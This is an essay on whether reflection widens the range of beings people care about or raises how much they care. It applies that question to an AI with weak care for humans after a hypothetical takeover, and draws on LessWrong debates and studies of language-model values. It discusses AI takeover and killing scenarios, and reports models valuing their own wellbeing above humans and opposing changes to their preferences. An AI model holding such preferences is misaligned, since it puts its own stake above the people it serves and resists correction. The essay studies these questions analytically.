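# Does reflection make people care about more beings, or care more? Scope and weight in moral concern, and what an AI with weak care for humans would need

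## What scope and weight mean, and how to tell them apart

Moral circle expansion is the growth over time in the range of beings whose interests people take into account. In the second century, the Stoic Hierocles described social circles around a person and thought that the person's duties were strongest towards those in the nearest circles. The historian William Lecky used the same image in 1869 and added that the circle widens over history. In 1981 the philosopher Peter Singer attributed much of this widening to reasoning. Anthis and Paez (2021), in *Moral circle expansion*, trace this history and argue that people should widen the circle further, ideally to include every sentient being, meaning any that can have good or bad experiences.

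People often tell a hopeful story in which thinking about what they valued led people to care about strangers and then about animals. This story combines two changes. More beings may come to count, which is a change in scope, and the beings who already count may come to matter more when their interests conflict with one's own, which is a change in weight. Either change can happen without the other, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

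### The terms

A sentiment is a felt concern for others, such as sympathy or pity, that can move someone to act. Reflection is reasoning about one's own values to make them consistent and well informed. A woman might be willing to report her neighbour for kicking a dog but not mind how farmers treat pigs. If she asks herself why she doesn't mind, she is reflecting. Growing fond of a pig might also lead her to object to how farmers treat them, but that would not be reflection.

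The scope of a sentiment or principle is the set of beings it covers. People usually picture scope as a moral circle, with the most favoured beings at the centre and the excluded ones outside. Weight is how much an agent gives up of its other interests for a being it cares about. When an agent cares about many beings, weight per target is the weight it gives to each one, and total weight is the sum across all of them.

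Suppose a man has always cared a little about dogs and cats. He reads that crabs probably feel pain, thinks it over and decides that crabs count too. He will now go slightly out of his way for a crab, as he already would for a dog, but he will do no more for a dog than before. His scope has grown, but his weight per target has not. Now suppose two brothers, polite but distant for years, become close on a long trip. One then turns down a better job abroad to stay near the other, who needs him no more than before. He gives his brother more weight, though his scope is unchanged.

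The usual definitions of moral circle expansion don't distinguish scope from weight. Anthis and Paez say a community's circle has expanded if and only if a number of entities that had less than full moral consideration at some earlier time now have more than they did then. A community could meet that definition by starting to care about crabs or by caring twice as much about dogs. Anthis and Paez do recognize that concern comes in degrees. They describe the circle as a "multidimensional gradient" that runs from wishing a being harm to caring about it more than about oneself, and that varies with physical distance, social distance and likeness to the self.

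Michael Aird, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that because moral circles have many dimensions, two people's circles can differ without either being larger. One person may care about all animals alive today and hardly at all about future beings, while another cares about humans in every century and about no animals. Aird also lists three reasons why someone might care more about one being than another: it may have a greater capacity for welfare, it may have a higher moral status, or they may be more certain that it matters at all. Reasoning could plausibly change a person's mind on each of these. But all three are reasons for ranking other beings against one another, so a person could settle them all without giving up anything more of her own for others.

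What people say about their concern is a poor guide to its weight. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* describes two hypothetical people. Mary believes that animals' interests matter but hasn't changed what she eats because it would take too much effort. John thinks that animals don't matter but is vegan because he believes that cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. In Anthis and Paez's terms, animals are in Mary's self-reported moral circle and John's choice-based one. Choices are better evidence of weight, but the reasons for them matter too, since John doesn't give things up for the animals' sake.

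Weight also differs from what Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) call moral depth, which is the complexity of the reasoning a person applies to a case, for instance how many viewpoints she considers or how far ahead she looks. Someone can reason about a beggar in great depth and still care too little to give him anything. *Bounded Morality*, their paper, argues that limited minds must trade depth against moral breadth, which is close to scope.

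An AI with weak care for humans would give them a real but very small weight among its many preferences, so they would be within its scope from the start. The hope is that if reflection makes people kinder, it might do the same for such an AI. But if reflection only widened the AI's scope, it would bring in other beings, perhaps animals or other AIs, with claims on the same resources. Humans would need either more weight or the luck that a little is enough. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* allows that a little might be enough in a future with very abundant resources, where a group might do well as long as decision-makers consider its interests to some minimal extent. The essay is sceptical, however, that concern which has reached some minimal level will predictably keep growing.

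### A budget for concern

A small model shows how far the two changes can come apart. An agent has 100 units of some resource to split between herself and N others. She picks the split that maximises

ln(own share) + w × ln(first other's share) + … + w × ln(Nth other's share)

Here w is the weight per target and N × w is the total weight. The logarithm makes each further unit add less value than the one before. She moves units around until the last unit is worth the same to her whoever has it, which happens when each other person's share is w times her own. So she keeps 100 / (1 + Nw), and each of the others gets 100w / (1 + Nw).

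| Case | Others covered | Weight per target | Total weight | Agent keeps | Others get in all | Each other gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.91 |
| Wider scope, same weight per target | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 0.091 |
| Wider scope, same total weight | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.0091 |
| Same scope, more weight | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 5 |

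If the agent widens her scope and keeps the weight per target, w, unchanged, she gives ten times as much in total. Each of the original ten people receives a tenth of what they did before, although she cares about them just as much. If her total weight stays fixed instead, she gives no more than at the start, and each of the ten receives a hundredth of what they did before. The original ten gain only when w increases.

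An observer who saw only the totals might well mistake the largest one in the table, 90.9, for a great increase in kindness towards everybody. That total comes from widening, and the original ten are no better off.

Anthis and Paez describe the same loss. A community with limited resources decides that a property it used to require for moral consideration is irrelevant, admits a much larger group, and shares its resources accordingly. The existing members end up much worse off than they would have been. Anthis and Paez raise this case as an objection to widening the circle, supposing that the old criterion was right. Part of their reply is that communities have wrongly excluded beings far more often than they have wrongly included them. That may be a good reason to widen the circle, but the earlier members would still have a smaller share.

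Two of the model's assumptions are questionable. The first is diminishing returns. If each further unit adds the same value instead, an agent with any w below 1 keeps all 100 units, and neither adding a thousand beings nor raising w tenfold from 0.01 to 0.1 makes her give any away. The second is that each unit benefits only one being. Clean air benefits everyone who breathes it, and with a good of that kind the small weights of a thousand people add up in favor of providing it, so the original ten may well be better off when she cares about more people.

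Real givers seem to fall between the table's two kinds of widening. Andreoni (2007), *Giving gifts to groups*, examines how "congestible" altruism is, meaning how the value of a gift to the giver depends on the number of people who share it. *Will donors give more if a gift is divided among fewer recipients?* (2011), a post written for fundraisers, reports an experiment in which people, on average, valued a dollar for each of x recipients at x to the power 0.68 times the value of a dollar for one. Someone who would give up $1 so that one person got a dollar would therefore give up about $2.55, not $4, so that four people got a dollar each. Total weight went up, but each of the four recipients counted for about 64 per cent as much as a lone recipient.

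In an experiment by Kesternich, Kosfeld and colleagues (2013), the total weight participants gave to others stopped rising as the number of people affected grew. Participants decided whether to provide a good at a fixed cost to each of several other people, the payers. They provided it significantly less often when there were three payers rather than one, as one would expect if they cared about the payers. Average provision did not change when the number rose to six and then to forty. If six payers and forty payers carry the same total weight, each of the forty counts for about 15 per cent as much as each of the six.

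It is less obvious whether charities compete in this way. *The Altruism Budget* (Gee and Meer, 2019) reviews research on whether donations to one organisation reduce donations to others. If they do, the money given to a newly discovered cause is partly money that older causes would have received.

### Near and far concern in one model

The budget model treats all others alike, but people care about some more than others. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (Ahlskog, 2017) presents a model with three motives. Self-interest covers one's own welfare. Narrow other-regard covers close kin and friends. Wide other-regard covers people who are distant, unseen or unlike oneself, along with causes such as the climate that concern no particular person. A person divides one limited good, such as money, effort or waking hours, among the three. The value of each portion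 grows with its square root, so returns diminish here too, and the best split gives each motive a share proportional to the square of its strength.

In a made-up example, a person has self-interest of strength 3, narrow regard of 2 and wide regard of 1. Out of 100 units, they keep 64, give 29 to family and friends and leave 7 for everyone else. If narrow regard rises to 3, the split becomes 47, 47 and 5. Strangers lose about a quarter of their share, although the person's regard for them has not changed. If narrow regard stays at 2 and self-interest falls to 2 instead, the split is 44, 44 and 11, and both groups gain. This is why Ahlskog recommends that anyone who wants to improve human behaviour try to weaken self-interest and leave sympathy alone.

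He offers some evidence that concern for those near and far changes separately. The drug MDMA increases empathy towards friends but not strangers, and people who become parents tend to favour kin more and to treat the wider group as less important. He also cites oxytocin, a hormone that seems to raise cooperation within a group and spite towards outsiders, but adds "if these effects are real". The MDMA result is a very clear example of concern growing stronger without growing wider, though it is about empathy, which is a feeling, while weight is a matter of what people give up.

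Ahlskog's wide regard attaches to the far group as a whole, so the number of people in that group doesn't enter his equations. If the group doubles in size, each member gets half as much regard. In this respect his model matches the row of the table where total weight stays fixed, and the payers' experiment suggests that people may treat large groups in roughly this way.

### Three checks on a claim about reflection

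Anyone who claims that reflection made a weak sentiment weigh more has to show three things, and the best-known examples of moral progress can fail on any of them.

It matters whether the sentiment was weak at the start. A doctor who has devoted her life to her patients, and who comes to see that prisoners deserve the same care, has extended a strong sentiment to new people. Her case is a good example of wider scope, but it doesn't show what reflection does to a weak concern that has always lost out to other interests. The concern must also be present to some degree. Ahlskog restricts his conclusions to people who have some prosocial motivation, however small, and his equations support this restriction, since a motive of zero strength gets nothing however much there is to share.

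People may give more to each target because they have become richer, without making a greater sacrifice. Ahlskog gives the example of a poor man who can spend very little on charity, then gets a high income and spends more, although his moral sentiments haven't changed. In the budget model, an agent who assigns ten others a weight of 0.01 each gives each of them 0.91 units from a budget of 100. If her budget rises to 1,000, she gives each of them 9.1 units, although her scope and weights are the same.

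The share of income given, which stays at 9.1 per cent in this model, can also mislead, because it can change when the agent's weights do not. Suppose that she needs 50 units to live on and applies the same weights only to what is left. She then gives away 4.5 per cent of her income when she has 100 units and 8.6 per cent when she has 1,000. Falling prices have a similar effect. *The hidden complexity of “moral circles”* points out that if cultured meat became cheap and indistinguishable from ordinary meat, fewer people's interests would conflict with those of animals. Animals might then do much better without anyone making a sacrifice for them.

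Better treatment of others may come from power, status or organisation rather than reflection. A group may win better treatment because it can now vote or strike, and a rich man may endow a hospital because he wants his name on it. Safety can also make people more inclusive. The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect a predator's chemicals in the water. They argue that "inclusivist morality is a luxury good", which develops where people grow up without signs of threat from other groups, mostly in well-resourced populations. On this account, people can become more inclusive without being persuaded by argument.

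Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral hard-wiring and moral enhancement*, think that Powell and Buchanan overrate how flexible human motives are. They accept that reasoning and culture can greatly change a society's official morality, the kind found in its laws and its leaders' speeches, but they believe that people's motives do not easily change to match it. For any moral advance, they therefore ask how far the norm has spread and how fully people act on it where it has spread. Reflection may explain much of the spread, but that concerns what people profess, and only how fully they act on the norm bears on weight.

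People can also become more willing to make sacrifices for others through practices that involve no argument. Ahlskog cites two studies in which people who had several weeks of mindfulness training were more likely than a control group to give up their chair to a stranger on crutches. That looks like a small increase in weight, but nobody had given them arguments about what they owed others. To attribute such an increase to reflection, we would want to compare people who had encountered an argument with people who had not, where both groups had similar incomes and equally little to fear from the beings in question.

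## Which of the two an AI with weak care for humans would need

Researchers who think AI may take control from humans disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. Some expect an AI with even slight care for humans would let them live, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. Others think slight care would almost never do people any good. Much of the argument comes from a 2023 exchange on the forum LessWrong between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum.

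### Christiano's case for a little kindness

Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. He measured it by the share of its resources that an agent would devote to this. He thought humans would together devote much more than a millionth of theirs. People kill cows to get something they want, but they wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI's kindness would be below one part in a trillion. He found such confidence odd because humans, the only example of smart minds that anyone can examine, have at least a million times more kindness than that.

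He also thought that an AI's preferences would probably be messy, with many parts. The more parts there are, and the less they fit together, the more likely it is that a trillionth of them are kind. Training would hardly select against kindness that small. Christiano answered the objection that humans are generalising from their own quirks, as a species that loved art might expect every mind to love art. He said that any species about to build a powerful AI would ask whether it would be kind, so the question doesn't come from humans happening to be kind.

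He accepted one argument on the other side. Evolution shaped humans when they were not yet very smart, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smart. If they trained it for long enough on tasks where kindness was a real handicap, it would eventually lose that kindness. He was not optimistic in general, and put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent.

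Christiano's AI starts with a small weight on humans and keeps it, so his argument doesn't depend on reflection making anyone kinder. Whether that weight is enough for the AI to spare humans depends on how much it would have to give up to do so.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that an AI with no care for humans would kill them because it could use the energy in the Sun and in living things, and would want to stop people from building a rival AI. Christiano replied in the comments that killing humans would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth liveable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake for the AI, he argued, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would decide the matter. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that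 on respecting gods they are pretty sure don't exist. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of this, added that an AI could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human, so the fear of a rival was no reason to kill anyone either.

Soares thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, once it had reflected and become as capable as it could, was almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He did not want to argue about tiny amounts of care in that thread.

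### A little sunlight

Some people argue that AI is safe because the solar system is large, so a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no need of Earth. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answered them with a calculation. Suppose the AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres, 150 billion metres from the Sun, and the Sun's light spreads out over a sphere. So Earth catches

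π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

of the light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that left a gap in its collectors for Earth would give up that share of its income. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 merely because he wouldn't miss it.

Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault could certainly spend $77 on an expensive cookie, and whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Some readers objected that Arnault has given something like $100 million to charity, but that doesn't contradict this narrower point. An AI that wanted to keep people alive would need little of the solar system's energy to do it. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

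In the budget model, where value grows with the logarithm of resources, even a very small weight on humanity would be enough. If humanity counts as a single recipient and the budget is the Sun's output, an AI that puts a weight of one in a million on humanity gives it almost exactly a millionth of that output, which is over 2,000 times what Earth receives now. Such an AI doesn't need more weight or wider scope, only care that lasts and has the right object.

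That result depends a great deal on how quickly returns diminish.

| How value grows with resources | Weight on humanity | Humanity's share of the Sun's output | Compared with the sunlight Earth catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | One in a million | One in a million | 2,200 times as much |
| Logarithm | One in a billion | One in a billion | 2.2 times as much |
| Logarithm | One in a trillion | One in a trillion | 1/450 as much |
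| Square root | One in a million | One in a trillion | 1/450 as much |
| In direct proportion | One in a million | None | None |

If value grows with the square root of resources, as in Ahlskog's model, an AI that gives humans a weight of one in a million would leave them only a trillionth of the resources. A trillionth of the Sun's output is too little light to keep Earth as it is, although it is still several hundred times the power that all human bodies use.

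The bottom row shows the linear trade-off. If reflection led this AI to give humans a thousand times as much weight, they would still get none of the sunlight. The weight would have to grow a millionfold before the AI gave up anything.

Yudkowsky has a reason to expect something like the bottom row. If training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, he argues, it could probably always satisfy at least one of them a little better by using a little more energy. An endless appetite for something else doesn't settle the question, though. Suppose the AI values its own projects in direct proportion to the energy they use, but values energy for humans logarithmically. It then maximises

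(1 − h) + 0.000001 × ln(h)

where h is the humans' share of the Sun's output. It stops giving when 0.000001 / h = 1, and so humans once again get a millionth. What matters is whether the first bit of energy that goes to humans is worth far more to the AI than later bits. That would be so if the AI wanted the people who exist now to go on living, because it can finish that job. If it wanted as many happy humans as possible, each new batch would be worth as much as the first, and its other projects would outbid them all.

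### Caring about the right thing

Soares conceded that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in exactly the right way, people would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that the AI would do it in the right way. It might grant people's wishes, and then only the most careful wishers would avoid harm. It would have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences meant letting the baby grow up. It might go by what people say they want, by what their choices suggest, or by what they would want if they were wiser, and these could lead to very different worlds.

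He also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He said he might pay $5 to give all the fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help the fish develop until they learned the meaning of friendship. This is a linear trade-off on a small scale. A person may care enough about giving fish what they want to choose it over any unrelated use of the $5, yet still prefer to spend the money on developing the fish. Similarly, an AI that cares about humans as they are could still favour improved humans over them, even if keeping the present ones would take very few resources.

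Christiano replied that when ordinary people try to help someone and find that he hates it, they try something else. They tend to respect his autonomy, and an AI that did the same would not need to work out anyone's ideal preferences to learn that people don't want to die. He thought that some utilitarians might "help" people in a way most of them would find as bad as murder, but that this was unusual. Soares also understood him to be arguing that, because humans have ended up caring about other creatures in a roughly sensible way, one might start with a 50 per cent chance that the next kind of mind would too. In Soares's paraphrase, arguments about the peculiarities of human history might lower that to 10 per cent, but not to 0.1 per cent.

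In response, Soares came to think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. The two men still disagree about how often a mind that cares about "what others want" would understand that phrase as the others do. They don't disagree here about weight or scope.

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI with partly humanlike values is quite different from one that has the full set of human values at a low weight. The AI with the full set might satisfy its other wants and then give humanity a small, pleasant corner of the universe. An AI that lacked only the taste for novelty might replay the same best day forever. Preferences also change one another.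 People who want to preserve nature might, if they could, edit out the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some edits of its own.

Yudkowsky and Soares list many ways in which an AI could care about people a little and still ruin things for them. They offer these as examples, not predictions, and a long list doesn't show that each one is likely or that good outcomes are rare. Christiano's reply also covers several of them, since an AI that asked people first would find that they objected. In most of the examples people are still alive, at least at first. Yudkowsky and Soares would count even a happy humanity kept in a terrarium as a tragedy, so part of the disagreement is over how good an outcome has to be.

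### Whether slight care would last

Habryka thought it possible but unlikely that an AI of roughly human ability would care about what others want. He doubted even more that the concern would survive further thought. Words such as "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preference" seem clear enough now, but he suspected that a much wiser mind would find them confused. People once felt that they owed something to gods in the sky and to the spirits that made their plants grow. Their descendants lost that concern because they stopped thinking in those terms, not because they decided to treat the gods harshly.

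He expected that, after enough reflection, he would see no reason to favour the beings alive in 2022 over better ones that could exist instead. An AI might similarly end up kind to some idealised human-like creature that might have very little in common with an actual person.

Christiano pointed out that this prediction applies to people as much as to AIs, and that most people would find it hard to believe. He did not think that humans, given time to reflect, would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures. He thought a mind that gave someone who exists no stronger claim than someone who merely could exist sounded like a utilitarian, and that such impartiality was very rare among people who aren't utilitarians. Habryka rejected the label. He meant that the concepts themselves would change, not that a drive to optimise would outweigh kindness. Neither had evidence about people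 who had reflected for as long as they were imagining.

Another participant argued that an AI with any trace of kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would find horrifying. That seems right for the things an agent cares about most. But a concern with a weight of one in a million gives the AI very little reason to protect it, and the AI might drop it if keeping it made its thinking slower or less tidy. Persistence is therefore a harder condition for weak care to meet than for strong care. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect a preference for "free people getting what they want" to disappear once a young AI begins to reflect and modify itself, but they say so in a footnote and give no separate argument for it.

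### What four kinds of AI would need

An AI that cares about every human, but too weakly, needs more weight, and adding other beings to its scope would do humans no good. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described an AI that would pay a dollar for your survival. That might be enough on Earth today, because nobody has to pay for air. If other AIs are taking the planet apart to build solar collectors, breathable air and a safe place to live become expensive, and a dollar won't buy them. War would make them more expensive too. In his comments on Soares's post, Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. AIs as a whole lose almost nothing from a delay of a few days, but one side in a conflict can lose its share of everything. If sparing people meant giving up a tenth of all it could have, an AI would need to value their survival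 100,000 times as much as an AI that values it at a millionth of the total.

An AI might instead care strongly about a few people, such as its users, and not at all about anyone else. With more weight, it would become more devoted to its users. Everyone else needs it to widen its scope, which it might do if it reasoned about consistency and asked why a user counts when her neighbour doesn't. The users would have to share, but they would still have plenty. If the AI had been spending 1 per cent of the Sun's output on them and now divided it equally among eight billion people, each person would have over twenty times as much power as the whole world uses today.

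The neighbours might benefit even before the AI reflects. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes niceness as giving some weight, for its own sake, to what other agents want. ("Clippy" is an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips.) Most users want their families and friends to live, and many want the same for strangers, so an AI that was nice to its users in this sense would give some weight to keeping those people alive.

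Neither more weight nor wider scope helps if the AI cares about a distorted idea of humans. One AI that Yudkowsky and Soares imagine turns everyone into digital minds to save matter, puts them in a simulated world and leaves them alone, and the first person to master that world becomes its permanent dictator. Another governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. More weight on humans would give either AI a reason to do the same thing on a larger scale, and wider scope would give it a reason to include more kinds of creature. The object of its care has to change. Reflection could correct that in an AI that wanted to do what people mean but had misunderstood them. An AI that wanted the distorted version for its own sake could understand people perfectly and still not change.

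Weak care that widens to many other minds may leave humans worse off. Suppose an AI spends a millionth of the Sun's output on humans, then decides that other minds count equally but keeps its total weight on others fixed. Once those minds outnumber humans by about 2,200 to one, humans get less than the sunlight Earth catches now. Nematodes, the tiny worms that are the most numerous animals, outnumber humans by far more than that, and Yudkowsky and Soares include a paradise for nematodes on their list. If the AI instead keeps its weight on each mind fixed, humans lose almost nothing until the total weight on the newcomers is large enough to compete with the AI's own projects.

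Minds that don't exist yet are more dangerous competitors, since an AI could keep making them as long as it had energy and could design them to need less of it than a human body does. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough utilitarian who wanted to maximize pleasure would have reason to use existing people's atoms for something that produced pleasure more efficiently. An AI whose kindness was concern for minds in general would likewise trade minds off linearly against each other, and the whole millionth could go to those that needed the fewest resources. Habryka's prediction leads in this direction. Carlsmith thinks being nice involves respecting boundaries, so a nice agent mostly leaves others to use what is theirs, even when it could use it better. An AI with that attitude could widen its scope without taking anything from people who already exist.

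### Exchange rates between lives in language models

These arguments assume that an AI gives humans some definite weight. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure how language models value different lives. They gave models pairs of outcomes, each a quantity of some good such as lives in a given country, and made them choose. From many such choices they estimated the utility of N units of each good and fitted the curve

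U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

with its own a and b for each good. The quantities at which two goods have equal utility give an exchange rate. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

The comparison between countries ranks other people against one another, so it doesn't measure what the model would give up for any of them. The comparison with its own wellbeing comes closer, though GPT-4o lost nothing by its answers. The logarithm fits well, but it describes how utility rises with the number of lives in hypothetical questions. An AI with that curve might still divide energy between people and its own projects quite differently than in the sunlight calculation.

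The ranking of countries disappeared when GPT-4o could give a neutral answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked it about every pair of the same 11 countries, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again seemed to value some nationalities more than others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so the two studies aren't exactly comparable, but the ranking does look like a product of the forced choice. They tested only countries, so we don't know whether GPT-4o's apparent preference for itself would also disappear.

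Other models also tend not to choose a side when the answer format allows it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the extra answers "equal preference" and "depends" when asking what they preferred. The models gave one of these between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. "Depends" need not mean indifference, since a person who says that whom she would save depends on the situation may care a great deal about everyone involved.

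When the models must choose, their answers are consistent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on four subjects, including countries and animals. The fitted utilities had an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent in predicting choices that were not used to fit them. Yet the paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Weight is a matter of what an agent does, and a model can give a very stable answer about whose life is worth more without that answer changing how it acts.

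Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the preferences are coherent. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most worth choosing, and compared each version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose an outcome less often when it gets better. The full-size GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41.3 per cent of comparisons with reasoning off and 58.6 per cent with reasoning on. The smallest GPT-5.4 model went from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, so turning reasoning on helped more than using the full-size model. The test is strict, since one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure.

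That experiment is the closest of these to a test of reflection, and it found more consistency. We can't infer from this whether the models also gave humans more weight, because a model could be consistent while always ranking its own wellbeing above a person's.

Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rate futures in which their preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models were more opposed to such changes, particularly where the original preference was strong. These ratings may be as sensitive to wording as the answers about countries. If they do reflect real preferences, a slight preference for human survival would be among those a model was least opposed to losing.

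## Philosophical arguments that reasoning widens concern

The hope that thinking would make an AI kinder draws on an older idea about people. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers have tried to explain how people who care mostly about their families come to care about strangers, and several attributed this largely to reasoning. They mostly described a change in scope, though some conflated it with a change in weight.

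### Hume on weak concern for strangers

In Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume denied that people love mankind merely as such. But he thought that the happiness or misery of any creature that can feel affects us a little when it is close by and we picture it vividly. He called this sympathy, the passing of feelings from one mind to another. On his account, sympathy had a very wide scope from the beginning, but it gave strangers little weight. People attend most to themselves, then to their relations and acquaintances, and give "only the weakest" attention to strangers.

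Hume wrote that people rarely love any single person more than themselves, but that in nearly everyone the kind affections, taken together, outweigh the selfish ones. His evidence was that the head of a household usually spends most of his fortune on his wife and children. In the budget model, a man who gives each of five relatives a weight of 0.3 keeps 40 of his 100 units, and each relative gets 12. He gives away most of what he has, though he loves no one as much as himself. If he also gives each of a thousand strangers a weight of 0.0001, the strangers share less than 4 units.

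Hume called this "confin'd generosity" and thought it almost as bad for a large society as selfishness, because people who love their families will fight over goods on their behalf. He thought benevolence to strangers was too weak to restrain the love of gain, but that people restrain themselves when they reflect that they will end up with more if everybody leaves everybody else's possessions alone. He compared them to two men who row a boat together without having promised each other anything. This reasoning makes a stranger's goods safe without making anyone care about him more. The arrangement lasts only while both sides gain from it, and an AI that had taken control might have nothing to gain from humans.

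Hume also had to explain why people in England approve equally of a virtue in China and one at home, even though sympathy fades with distance. He answered that we correct for our position. A diligent servant may arouse more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does, but the master doesn't conclude that the servant is the better man, because he knows he would love Brutus more if he stood equally near to him. Without such corrections, everyone would judge from his own position and people could hardly talk to one another about character. So they settle on what Hume called "steady and general points of view". In *Of goodness and benevolence*, a later section of the same book, he compared this with eyesight, where things look smaller from far away but nobody thinks they have shrunk.

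Hume admitted that the correction changes judgments more reliably than feelings. The heart "does not always take part" with the general standard, though that standard is good enough for conversation, sermons, plays and schools. Sympathy with the public interest can determine what we praise and blame but is "too weak to controul our passions". If Hume was right, reflection could make everyone's moral opinions impartial while hardly changing how they spend their money.

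In one passage of the *Treatise*, Hume allows judgment a little more power. A man who feels no gratitude may dislike himself for it and do grateful things from a sense of duty, hoping to acquire the feeling by practice. His judgment moves him to act, but Hume thought this could happen only where the missing motive is common in human nature, so that the man has learned from other people what gratitude is and why they admire it. Similarly, he thought politicians can stretch natural sentiments beyond their original bounds, but "nature must furnish the materials".

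### Lecky and Darwin on the growth of sympathy

In *History of European Morals* (1869), William Lecky described a circle of concern that widens from the family to a class, a nation, a group of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. He also made a claim about weight, writing that people are born with benevolent feelings much weaker than their selfish ones and that the function of morals is to reverse this order. He did not explain how either change would bring about the other.

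Lecky also thought that people can use reasoning to settle particular moral questions only by appealing to principles they know by intuition, such as that kindness is better than malice. He even thought that understanding might weaken some feelings, because people who see how far circumstances shape character and opinion become less hateful and more charitable, but also somewhat less zealous.

Darwin gave reason a larger part in his account of the same growth in *The descent of man* (1871). As small tribes unite into larger communities, he wrote, each person would see by "the simplest reason" that he ought to extend his sympathies to all members of his nation, including those he has never met. Once he has done that, only "an artificial barrier" keeps his sympathies from reaching people of all nations and races. This looks like an argument from consistency. If a man already cares about a countryman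 he has never met, he can hardly justify not caring about a foreigner on the grounds that he has never met her. The argument doesn't settle how much he should care about either of them compared with his brother or himself.

Darwin wrote that kindness to animals seems to arise from our sympathies becoming "more tender and more widely diffused". More tender sympathies would presumably carry more weight, and more widely diffused ones have a larger scope. He expected the two to grow together but gave no argument that they must. He also did not credit this last step, the extension of sympathy to animals, to reasoning. In his account, a few people honour and practise the virtue, the young learn it from instruction and example, and it eventually becomes part of public opinion.

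Elsewhere in the book he did explain how concern for others might come to prevail over self-interest. A hungry or vengeful man acts on whichever impulse is stronger at the time. Later the hunger or desire for revenge has passed and he remembers it only faintly, while his social instinct is as strong as ever. Comparing the two, he feels regret and resolves to act differently. After long habit, his desires may give way to his sympathies without a struggle.

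Of these older texts, this comes closest to saying that reflection makes a concern weigh more. It also suggests that a concern too weak to guide someone's action at the time could guide later actions because it lasts. But Darwin added that if the selfish desire still seems as strong as the social instinct when the man looks back, he will not keenly regret having followed it, and only the disapproval of others or the fear of punishment may be left to restrain him. An AI's desire for energy need not come and go as hunger does. If its desire for more solar collectors never faded and was always stronger than its desire for humans to live, it would not regret having acted on it.

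### Singer's case for impartial reasoning

*The Expanding Circle* (Singer, 1981) makes the fullest case that reasoning widens moral concern. Singer thought that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect kin and members of one's own community. People then reasoned within their customs, much as English common-law judges argue over whether an old precedent covers a new case. Eventually, someone questioned the customs themselves. For example, when Athenians told Socrates that justice meant paying one's debts, he asked whether a man should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who had since gone mad. Knowing about other societies also helps people question their own customs, because they see that other customs are possible.

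Singer argued that later generations keep such advances and build on them unless something crushes the advances first, which is why he called reasoning "inherently expansionist". In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, he compared beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator that leads out of sight, and said that after the first step, how far we travel doesn't depend on our will.

Singer thought the escalator led towards impartiality. Someone who has to justify her conduct to her whole society can't just say that it suits her. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on which person she is. Singer extended this into the principle that an ethical decision must give equal weight to the interests of everyone it affects. He imagined having to choose between dinner with three friends and a visit to his sick father. To decide, he would imagine living each of the five lives, including his own.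 He should visit his father, because his father's disappointment would outweigh the three friends' mild regret and his own lost enjoyment combined.

His own enjoyment gets no extra weight in that sum. In the budget model, equal weight means a w of 1, and an agent who gave ten other people equal weight would keep only 9.1 of her 100 units. So Singer's principle concerns weight as well as scope, and it requires far more than giving additional beings some weight.

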